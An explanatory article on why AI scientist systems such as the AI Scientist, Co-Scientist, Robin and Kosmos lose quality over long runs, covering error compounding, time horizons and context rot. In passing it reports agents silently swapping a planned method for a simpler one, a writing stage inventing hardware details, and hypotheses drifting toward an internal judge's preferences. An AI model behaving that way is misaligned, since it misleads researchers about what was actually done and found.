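# How AI scientist systems degrade over long autonomous runs

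## What AI scientist systems do during a run

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models to carry out several stages of research, from hypothesis to report, largely by itself. A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the scaffold (or "harness" in some papers), lets it search the literature, run code, use files, and keep some form of memory. The scaffold calls the model repeatedly until the work ends or the budget runs out. A run is one continuous attempt at a research goal, from the first instruction to the final report, and lasts from a few hours to several days.

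Efforts to automate discovery go back to the 1970s, when DENDRAL worked out chemical structures and the Automated Mathematician searched for new mathematical concepts. These programs searched spaces that experts had defined by hand. Language models are less restricted because they can write arbitrary code and prose. In August 2024, a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities released the AI Scientist. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) put the cost of taking a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper at under $15. In 2025, Sakana's team released a successor, Google presented Co-Scientist, and the nonprofit FutureHouse presented Robin. The four systems differ a good deal in how much of the research they leave to people.

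### From question to self-review

Lu and colleagues describe one run of the 2024 system in detail from start to finish. People chose the field, diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. They also supplied a small working codebase. The model then proposed ideas one at a time, and each time it was given its archive of earlier ideas. Its sixth idea was to split the denoising network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail. The model attached an experimental plan and scored the idea 9 out of 10 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty. It searched the literature only after this step, using the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to weed out ideas too close to published work. Other systems read the literature before forming hypotheses.

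The coding assistant Aider listed experiments to run, edited the code, ran it, and used the results to plan the next experiment. After weak early results, it revised the small network that weighs the two branches against each other. Implementation drift, in which the agent replaces the planned method with a simpler one when the work becomes difficult, can begin during this experimental stage. The analysis consisted of plots and comparisons with the unmodified network. Aider then wrote an eleven-page report by filling in an empty conference template section by section.

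The last stage was self-review, in which the system assesses its own results or draft. A reviewer built on the model GPT-4o gave the paper a 5 and recommended rejection; accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 6. The reviewer missed the most telling flaw. One layer of the network enlarged the input to the local branch, but the code then used only the first two dimensions of the result, so the branch received an input no bigger than before. The review included a request for more detail about the layer, but the reviewer could hardly have found the error because it had only the text of the PDF, not the code. Lu and colleagues found it by reading the code. Their reading was an outside check, meaning a test that the agent doing the work does not control. Other outside checks include using a proof checker or rerunning the code.

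In this run, the agent could track its progress with a measure of the distance between generated and real data. It had no measure of whether its explanation of the improvement was right, and Lu and colleagues suspected that the gain had a different cause from the one given in the paper. A task is open-ended when the agent has no score that measures whether it is getting closer to an answer. Much of research is open-ended in this sense, even when part of it has a benchmark.

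### How work passes between stages

During a run, a model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If information from earlier in the run is no longer in the window, the model can't use it unless it is put back.

The simplest scaffolds keep the whole history in the context window, which works until the history no longer fits. Compaction then replaces the history with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. Anything the summary omits is lost unless it was saved in a file that a later step opens. A main agent can also start a subagent, a separate model session that does one piece of the work. The subagent typically receives an instruction without the discussion that led to it, and it returns a report that omits most of the work it did.

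Coherence means keeping the question, earlier decisions and earlier results available throughout a run and continuing to use them. Information can remain available without being used. For example, a decision may be saved in a file that no later step reads. In instruction drift, the model follows an instruction less and less as the run goes on, even though the instruction is still in its context.

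In the denoising paper, the handover from experiments to writing only partly worked. The main results table matched the experimental logs exactly, including the rounding. But the paper named V100 processors as the hardware, when the experiments had run on H100s. Lu and colleagues point out that the agent could not have known which processors it was using. The hardware was missing from the record, so the writing stage guessed, although it had been instructed to use only real results from the notes and figures. The paper also called some results "Run 2", a label from the log that means nothing to a reader.

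Someone judging a run can make the same comparison between what the handover notes contained and what the next stage wrote. If the notes lack the relevant fact, the record is the first place to look for the cause of the error. If the report contradicts a fact in the notes, a better memory might not have prevented the error.

### The AI Scientist, with and without templates

For the 2024 version, a person writes the template, which consists of code that reproduces a small training run, a plotting script, the skeleton of a paper, and one or two sample ideas. Lu and colleagues tried the system on diffusion models, small language models and "grokking", the sudden late improvement that some networks show in training. Everything after the template is automatic and sequential. The system runs up to five experiments, each building on the one before, and Aider has up to four attempts to repair code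 that crashes or overruns. After each experiment, Aider writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes these notes as a form of memory. The system uses them to plan the next experiment and to write the results section of the paper.

The straight line turned out to be short-sighted, in the judgment of Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, who replaced it with a tree. The template went as well. The successor writes its own first script and takes most datasets from the public Hugging Face repository. It also searches the literature while it forms its ideas. An agent that manages the experiments then leads the work through four stages:

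- a minimal working prototype
- tuning of settings such as the learning rate
- the main research agenda
- ablations, which alter or remove one component at a time to find out what it contributed

Each node of the tree is one experiment, stored with its plan, script, error messages, running time, measurements, figures and other models' comments on them. If the code crashes or a vision model finds fault with the figures, the system marks the node as buggy. The system extends several nodes at once, sometimes picking a buggy one to repair and otherwise picking the one a model rates most promising. It also keeps a list of the settings and ablations it has already tried, so it does not rely on a model's recall to avoid repeating them.

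At the end of a stage, a model picks the best node, which becomes the root of the next stage. The system reruns that node with different random seeds to show how stable its result is, but doesn't continue the other branches. If the model picks a node with good-looking curves but a faulty dataset, every later stage inherits the fault, even though the run has kept all its records. Information is also lost during the write-up, when a separate script rebuilds the figures from saved data and stage summaries, and a reasoning model then drafts the paper in a single pass before revising it.

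Within a single run, both versions work end to end, provided that the research is machine learning done entirely on a computer. People still made some of the choices behind the published results. To produce manuscripts for a workshop, Yamada and colleagues supplied the workshop's theme, changed the prompt once to get more applied ideas, and chose three of about forty ideas. They ran each idea several times with different random seeds and submitted the best manuscript for each. They did not edit the text, code or results. One of the three manuscripts scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold.

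Yamada and colleagues liken this selection to a professor deciding which student's paper is ready to go out. Lu and colleagues add, in the journal version, that the same papers would have been produced without the filtering, but mixed in with others and at a higher total cost. Both points are fair with respect to autonomy. But one selection criterion was whether the code implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, which is what someone with the output of a single run would need to find out. The three manuscripts also don't give a success rate. Yamada and colleagues wanted to know whether at least one paper could pass, and left the question of how often for later.

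### Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist covers a smaller part of research and leaves the rest to scientists. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper, "Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist", on 19 May 2026. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had already described in detail how the system works, and Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) lists the same agents. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, using anything from a sentence to a long document with hundreds of papers attached. They can later add constraints, criticism or their own hypotheses.

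Six specialised agents then work on the goal:

- The Generation agent reads the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
- The Reflection agent criticises them. A quick first review without any search discards the weak ones, and a full review checks the survivors against published work. A deeper review breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and tests each one out of context.
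- The Ranking agent runs a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A new hypothesis enters at 1200 and gains or loses points in pairwise comparisons. The leading hypotheses meet in debates of several turns, the others in a single exchange.
- The Proximity agent groups similar ideas and finds duplicates.
- The Evolution agent combines, simplifies and rewrites the leaders.
- The Meta-review agent collects the criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' prompts for the next round. It also writes the final overview.

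A Supervisor agent assigns tasks. It periodically calculates how many hypotheses await review, how the tournament is going and which ways of generating ideas are doing well, then stores these figures in a persistent "context memory". Later rounds use that memory, and the system can restart from it after a crash. A run's continuity therefore depends more on stored states and summaries than on one long conversation. The figures show when a line of ideas is losing its matches, but the reasons reach later rounds largely through summaries of recurring objections, which could omit a rare but decisive one.

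Google DeepMind reports that most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, using web search and databases such as ChEMBL and UniProt. This is still self-review, because the same system produces and rates the ideas. People in laboratories did the outside checks, testing, among other things, proposed leukaemia drugs on cell lines and proposed targets for liver fibrosis on miniature lab-grown livers. The system that *Nature* described in May runs no experiments, so it is not end to end. Gottweis and colleagues wanted a collaborator for scientists and disclaimed any aim of automating the whole process.

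In August 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues moved that boundary by connecting Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin materials from vapour (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*). Co-Scientist designed a route for making MXenes, a family of layered two-dimensional materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to them.

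### Robin

Robin covers more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist, though people still take part in it. *Nature* published the paper, "A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery", on the same day in May 2026, a year after the preprint, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The system coordinates three agents. Crow writes short literature summaries, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses data by writing and executing code in a notebook.

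A user gives Robin the name of a disease. For dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the top-ranked proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and named 30 existing drugs. Falcon wrote an evaluation of each, and the language model ranked the drugs.

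People then chose the top five candidates and replaced the test material that Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads, which they already had. They did the laboratory work, uploaded the data and told Robin what kind of analysis to run. Finch's choices vary between attempts, so it can analyse the same data up to ten times independently, and a further step extracts a consensus. One of the five drugs worked. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and a new list of drugs, and people tested ten of those. The best was ripasudil, an approved glaucoma drug.

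Finch estimated ripasudil's effect at 7.5 times the control, while a human analysis of the same experiment estimated it at 1.75 times. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, reported that human analysts had confirmed Finch's conclusions. The analysts did agree that the drug had an effect, but the two estimates differ by a factor of more than four. Ghareeb and colleagues describe one difference between the two methods, a correction for background signal, but report that the correction was minimal, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The gap also shows the limits of a consensus among repeated analyses by one agent, which can average out random variation but not a bias that all the analyses share.

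Robin began as an agent that chose its next tool. It almost always called the tools in the same order, so Ghareeb and colleagues rewrote it as a notebook with a fixed order. The program now determines which stage comes next, so the model doesn't have to keep track. The model can still choose a poor mechanism or misread the data. Of these four systems, Robin is probably the one in which a failure is least likely to come from losing track of the plan.

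*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's announcement by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), credits Robin with all the hypotheses, choices of experiment, data analyses and main figures, but not with the paper's text. It states that people carried out the physical experiments, and the preprint calls Robin "semi-autonomous". Finch also relies heavily on prompts from domain experts. Nature Asia's summary of the two May papers reports that both teams expect a scientist always to be in the loop. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) cautions that most of the hypotheses in both papers were of a simple kind, that a given drug will work for a given disease.

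### Three measures of length

The length of a run can mean clock time, model steps or human time. Clock time is the time from the first instruction to the final report, including waiting. Model steps are the actions the system took, though one scaffold may count tool calls and another whole experiments. Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the same work. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles about every seven months. METR measures that length in human time, so a model may take minutes to finish a task that would take a person several hours. The trend therefore does not show how long a system can usefully keep running.

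| System | Clock time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, 2024 | About 12 hours for a batch of some 50 ideas on eight H100 processors | Up to 5 experiments per idea, with up to 4 repair attempts each |
| AI Scientist without templates | Several hours to about 15 for one paper, sometimes longer | At most 57 experiment nodes in the 2025 version (21, 12, 12 and 12 by stage) |
| Co-Scientist | Not fixed; the Supervisor decides when to stop | Grows with the computing budget |
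| Robin | Depends on the laboratory; the cells alone need more than a week to prepare | For the first drug list, 30 long reports and 300 paired comparisons |

Clock time is the easiest of the three to report and often the least informative. Robin's context window does not fill up while its cells grow. In a template-free AI Scientist run, the code for a single node may take up to an hour but add only a few lines of results to the next model call's input. The 2024 figure averages about a quarter of an hour per idea, but each idea takes longer than that because the system handles ideas in parallel. FutureHouse's figure of two and a half months covers the time from Robin's conception to the paper's submission, which includes building the software, so it is not the length of a run.

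Many of the 57 nodes are on different branches, so they do not form a single chain of 57 decisions. An error passes only to a node's descendants, so for inherited mistakes the longest chain of dependent steps matters more than the total number of steps. The same is true of later systems such as Kosmos, which run many agents at once.

The length of that chain matters because long runs can go wrong more often even if the quality of the work doesn't decline. Suppose each of *n* dependent steps has the same chance *p* of introducing an error that nobody corrects. The chance that the run stays free of errors is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 90 per cent after ten steps, 61 per cent after fifty and 37 per cent after a hundred, although the hundredth step is as good as the first. Degradation is a fall in the quality of each further step as the run goes on, which in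 this model means that *p* rises. A flawed final report can result from a constant error rate or from degradation, and telling them apart requires judging individual steps from early and late in the run.

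## Measuring whether a longer run gives better or worse research

Suppose two AI scientist systems each carry out runs of 100 dependent steps. System A makes an error in 2 per cent of its steps throughout. System B's error rate starts at 1 per cent and climbs steadily to 3 per cent. If nobody repairs the errors, each system completes about 13 per cent of its runs without an error. Only System B degrades, but nobody could tell that from the two success rates.

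### Constant risk, rising risk and repair

The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* applies only when every step carries the same risk. When the risk changes between steps, the chance of an error-free run is the product of each step's chance of avoiding an error, (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Systems A and B have the same chance of an error-free run over 100 steps, but after 50 steps 36 per cent of A's runs and 47 per cent of B's are still free of errors. Measuring success rates at several lengths can therefore distinguish systems that match at one length. When the success rate is plotted against run length on a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant risk gives a straight falling line and a rising risk gives a line that bends downwards.

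If the system catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors before any later step builds on them, the risk of an uncorrected error in each step falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*), and the chance of a sound run of *n* steps becomes (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent and 100 steps, that chance is 37 per cent without repair, 61 per cent if the system repairs half its errors, and 90 per cent if it repairs nine in ten. One way a longer run can give better research is therefore by using the extra hours to rerun code or check sources, which raises *r*, instead of adding new steps, which raises *n*.

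The share of runs with no uncorrected error depends on all of these:

| Risk of error at each step | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 61% | 37% |
| 2%, constant | 36% | 13% |
| Rising from 1% to 3% over 100 steps | 47% | 13% |
| 2%, constant, with half the errors repaired | 61% | 37% |
| 1% in half the runs, 5% in the other half | 34% | 19% |

The last row shows how pooling runs with different failure risks can mislead. Only 34 per cent of the runs survive the first 50 steps, but 55 per cent of those survive the next 50. The system appears to improve because most of the higher-risk runs have failed by the halfway point, but no individual run gets better. The same effect can hide real degradation, because it bends the line upwards and can offset the downward bend caused by a rising risk.

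A rise in uncorrected errors can come from more mistakes or from fewer repairs. Compaction, for example, might delete details that a check needs, so that repairs fail while the agent makes mistakes at the same rate as before. To tell which is happening, an analyst needs a list of errors that records the step at which each one entered and the step, if any, at which it was caught. Errors that enter late in a run also have fewer steps in which to be caught. A fair comparison gives every error the same number of steps, for instance by counting those still uncorrected ten steps after they entered.

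Late steps may also be harder than early ones, since a project often begins with loading data and ends with interpreting it. One test gives a late step to a fresh session of the same model, with a correct account of the work so far. If the fresh session does clearly better, something in the accumulated history was harming the original run. If both do badly, the step is probably beyond the model, and a shorter run would not have helped.

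### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's context window usually contains its own earlier work, including the mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested the effect of this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a task much simpler than research that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that gave each word a number, and at each turn it had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. Accuracy still fell over successive turns, even in models that made almost no mistakes at the start.

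That fall in accuracy could come from the length of the history or from the errors in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories of the same length with different shares of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the same late turn. More errors in the history led to more errors in the next answer, an effect they called self-conditioning. Larger models still showed it, but models that reasoned before each answer largely did not. The experiment shows that the risk of an error at each step can rise for a reason other than forgetting, but the size of the effect in a real run is uncertain because the task is far from research and many current AI scientist systems use reasoning models.

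Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it affects how errors cluster but not the share of error-free runs. If every step has a 1 per cent risk of error, about 8 per cent of 100-step runs contain three or more errors. If each error adds another percentage point to the risk, about 25 per cent do. In both cases, 37 per cent of runs have no errors. A few unusually hard runs can also produce clusters, so an experiment like the one with artificial histories gives stronger evidence. The experimenter corrects the error in the record, restarts the run from that point and checks whether the later steps improve.

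### Task length and the half-life of success

Most of the available data on length compares short tasks with long ones and doesn't follow individual runs from start to finish. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) tested people and AI agents on 170 tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed the results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) and found that they fitted well with a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task.

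In Ord's model, each agent has a half-life *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and 12.5 per cent of three-hour tasks. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, it needs tasks of about 19 minutes, and for 99 per cent, tasks of under one minute. Ord suggested that success falls with length because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Human success fell more slowly with length than the model predicts, possibly because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task.

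If agents degraded badly during long tasks, their success should fall faster than a constant risk predicts, so Ord's result is some evidence against strong degradation on those tasks. But the fit doesn't establish that the risk is constant within a run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a half-success point of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had even odds, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail on only about 3 per cent of tasks. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between tasks. Mixing tasks that are easy and hard for the agent bends the curve upwards, as in the last row of the table, and could cancel the effect of a risk that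 rises within each run.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. This also departs from the simple model, in which a constant risk per human minute would make the 30-minute tasks much harder because they have 15 times the exposure. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

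METR summarises its results with the 50 per cent time horizon, the human completion time at which a model's fitted success rate crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the data cover about 230 tasks from some 80 families, each scored pass or fail. The tasks are well specified, and a program can score most of them.

The horizon has risen so fast that METR has had trouble measuring it. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for them were guesses. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, it published an update with a new set of tasks, *AI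 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 estimate was every seven months.

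The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon on checkable software tasks is therefore weak grounds for trusting a week of open-ended research, where a program can't check whether an answer is good.

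METR also excludes work that divides into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or model calls could divide them up. This distinction matters for Kosmos because its developers measured its output in months of human work.

### How Kosmos holds a run together

Edison Scientific, a commercial spinout of FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025 and redesigned it in 2026. The original version analyses existing data and does no laboratory work. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) started from the premise that earlier agents could take only a limited number of actions before losing coherence. To address this, they built a structured world model, a shared store of findings outside any one agent's context window.

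A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective. Kosmos then works in cycles, starting up to ten tasks in parallel in each cycle. Some tasks go to agents that analyse data and others to agents that search the literature. An agent's session, from receiving its task to returning a result, is called a rollout. At the end of each cycle, Kosmos adds summaries of the results to the world model, then queries it to choose the next tasks. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports, citing for every statement either a paper or the code notebook that produced the result.

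A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average it includes 166 data-analysis rollouts and 36 literature rollouts, which together write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. No single agent has to remember all this, because each analysis agent writes about 250 lines on average and then finishes, while the world model continues from cycle to cycle. This design removes one cause of lost coherence, an overfull context window, but it depends heavily on the summaries. If a summary omits a warning about the data, agents in later cycles will plan and work without it.

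### How accurate the reports are

To check accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists, who did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited, tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They found 79.4 per cent of the statements accurate.

The experts supported 85.5 per cent (47 of 55) of statements from data analysis and 82.1 per cent (23 of 28) of those from the literature, but only 57.9 per cent (11 of 19) of synthesis statements, which interpret the two together. Because there were only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent.

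Compounding errors might explain part of the gap. If each synthesis statement depended on one data result and one literature result, and these failed independently, both would be right about 70 per cent of the time. The observed accuracy of 57.9 per cent is lower, which suggests that Kosmos also misinterprets results, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

In one of the seven discoveries described in the paper, Kosmos analyzed the data correctly but drew a conclusion the data could not support. It received measurements of small molecules in the brains of cooled mice and had to explain why cooling protected them. Its estimates for the 15 most important molecules matched the unpublished human analysis almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.998), and it reached the same main conclusion, that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But it also ruled out that the cells were making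 new ones. Testing that claim requires measuring how fast the molecules form over time, and the data held only the amounts present at one moment. Kosmos did not make this error because it had lost information.

### What the later cycles of Kosmos added

Mitchener and colleagues also asked academic groups to evaluate runs at cycles 5, 10 and 20. Seven scientists estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them an average of 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. The estimate roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20.

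On this measure, the value of the work doubled while the number of cycles quadrupled. If the work was worth 6.14 months at cycle 20, it was worth about 3.07 months at cycle 5. The first five cycles therefore contributed an average of about 0.6 months each, and the next fifteen about 0.2 months each, roughly a third as much.

The linear scaling claimed in the paper's abstract is for a different measure, the number of valuable findings. In the company's announcement, also titled *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) extend the claim to the estimates of working time and call the result one of the first scaling laws for scientific research. A straight line fits the time estimates only if it starts at about two months of value at cycle zero, before Kosmos has done anything. A curve with diminishing returns fits about as well. If value grows with the square root of the number of cycles, it also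 doubles from cycle 5 to cycle 20. At cycle 10 the straight line predicts about 4.1 months and the square-root curve about 4.3, a difference too small to detect with seven estimates that have a spread of 2.5 months.

The raters were beta users who had supplied the research objectives, and the academic collaborators named in the announcement are also authors of the paper. Blinded evaluation of the shorter runs makes it less likely that raters gave longer runs more credit just for their length, although they could have guessed a run's length from the number of findings in its report. The raters estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions, which measures effort. A wrong conclusion can take months to reach, so the estimates could rise even as accuracy fell.

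Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that such estimates are suspect and offer two others. The first uses three discoveries that people had already made. The original work took about four months each time, though the scientists may have been doing other things as well. The second adds up the activity in an average run, at 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. That comes to 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about 4.1 months. This total grows with every paper and analysis, even if the run has gone completely off course. By METR's definition, much of it is many short tasks done in parallel.

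Despite their scaling law, Rodriques and Hinks also report that, in their experience, Kosmos is more likely to pursue spurious correlations or other unpromising lines the longer it runs. They expect that the value of a run might eventually fall with further depth, and they think preventing this probably requires better underlying models. They are describing poor judgment, since a better memory of the objective would not show which correlation is worth pursuing.

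Kosmos could produce more false findings in later cycles even if it tested every hypothesis as competently as before. Suppose it tries the most plausible ideas first, so that half the relationships it tests early are real but only one in twenty of those it tests late are. Suppose also that each test detects 80 per cent of real relationships and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of false ones. Then 94 per cent of the early positive results would be real, but only 46 per cent of the late ones would be. A careful scientist would stop or demand stronger evidence as the ideas became less plausible.

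Breaking down the published accuracy figures by cycle could have tested this explanation, but Mitchener and colleagues report them only by type of statement. Kosmos's citations would make the comparison possible, because each cited notebook and paper came from a particular cycle. But it would need more than 102 statements, because with 51 early and 51 late ones, a fall in accuracy of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

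With a fixed budget, the useful comparison is one 20-cycle run against four 5-cycle runs on the same question. By the raters' estimates, the four short runs would be worth about 12 months of work if their findings never overlapped. If half of that value was duplicated, they would match the long run. Edison's team often runs Kosmos several times on one objective to sample different lines of research. But a short run can't build a tenth analysis on the result of a ninth, so the long run is worth more when the question needs a deep chain of reasoning.

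### Why Co-Scientist's rising ratings are weak evidence

The ratings for Google's Co-Scientist also improve with computing time, but the system assigns them itself. Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses from many research goals into ten equal groups by the order in which the system produced them. Both the highest Elo rating and the average of the ten highest rose from group to group.

A high Elo rating shows only that a hypothesis beats its rivals in the tournament, and the hypothesis may still be false. Tournament feedback goes to the agents that write and revise hypotheses, so they receive more information about what the Ranking agent selects as the run continues. Ratings would rise whether the hypotheses became better science or only came to match its selection criteria more closely.

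The number of ideas compared also matters. If a system keeps drawing ideas from the same distribution, the best of 100 will usually score higher than the best of ten, even though the average idea is no better. The higher score reflects a better idea if the judge can recognise good ideas, but if the judge has a consistent bias, the winner from the larger set will fit that bias more closely.

Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings are automatic and not based on independent ground truth. They tested the judge on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is evidence that the ratings carry some information, but the test didn't cover new research hypotheses, which have no known answers to check against.

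Human specialists also assessed outputs for eleven research goals. On average, they preferred Co-Scientist's outputs to those of other AI models and rated them higher for novelty and potential impact. This suggests that the whole process produces better proposals than a single model does. It doesn't show that proposals from the tenth hour are better than those from the second, because the specialists compared finished outputs from different systems. The laboratory tests have the same limit, since scientists tested selected final candidates. To measure the effect of time, specialists would have to compare early and late hypotheses from the same run, without knowing which were which.

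### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that agents' success on everyday research tasks had generally risen since January across several task lengths, measured by the time a person would need. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figures left out cases where it was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, so people were supplying some of the repair in the compounding formula. A success rate that includes such tasks is weak evidence of how an agent would do in an unattended run.

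OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), therefore gives a more useful number, the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), this share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

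Longer tasks still fail more often, but less often than a constant risk per human hour would predict. Under Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. In October, 46 per cent of the shorter tasks succeeded, so the model predicts about 21 per cent for the longer ones, well below the 35 per cent that OpenAI observed. In March, the rate for shorter tasks was 23 per cent, which predicts about 5 per cent for the longer ones, and OpenAI observed 13 per cent. These data therefore don't show the extra failures on longer tasks that strong degradation would cause. They can't rule out such degradation, because researchers choose what to delegate and may hand over a long task only when it looks suitable for an agent. OpenAI gives a similar warning about the trend from March to October, because researchers may have changed what they assigned.

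The rates are also far lower than a reader might expect from METR's horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths at 80 per cent success and found that extrapolations of METR's results were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam estimated the METR figures from scores on a general capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. A large gap is still plausible because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

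Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgment, while the agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

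## Forgetting earlier decisions and replacing the planned method

One possible reason long runs fail more often is that the agent loses information it needs. A success rate alone can't identify this cause. Suppose an agent decides early on to leave out a faulty dataset. The decision is text in the model's context window, and the model may use it less as the history grows, even though it is still there. When the window fills, the history is compacted into a summary, which may omit the decision. A later stage that reads only the summary can then include the faulty dataset.

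### Long histories weaken a model before its window is full

A model's performance can fall as its input grows, even when the input contains everything it needs, a decline known as context rot. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by between 13.9 and 85 per cent as the input grew, even though they could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly and the input was well within the length their developers claimed to support. Performance dropped by a similar amount when the evidence came immediately before the question. A model can therefore reason less well with an early decision even when that decision is still in its context window and easy to find.

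Newer models cope much better with long inputs. In MRCR, a common retrieval test, the model must reproduce the answer to one of eight similar requests hidden in a long conversation. GraphWalks instead requires the model to trace routes through a network from a long list of links. Both tests measure length in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Model | Test | Shorter input | Longer input |
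|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | MRCR | 57.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | About 36% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

The GPT-5.4 figures come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), the other MRCR scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the GraphWalks scores from Agentpedia, which took them from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Between March and September 2026, finding one item in a very long history went from unreliable to nearly solved for the best model. Combining many items from across the history is closer to what research needs, and in June performance on that task still fell clearly as the history grew longer.

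The decline also makes agents stop trying sooner. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four flagship models, searching for hard-to-find answers, gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before they had filled their context windows. Methods that kept the context shorter led the models to resume searching.

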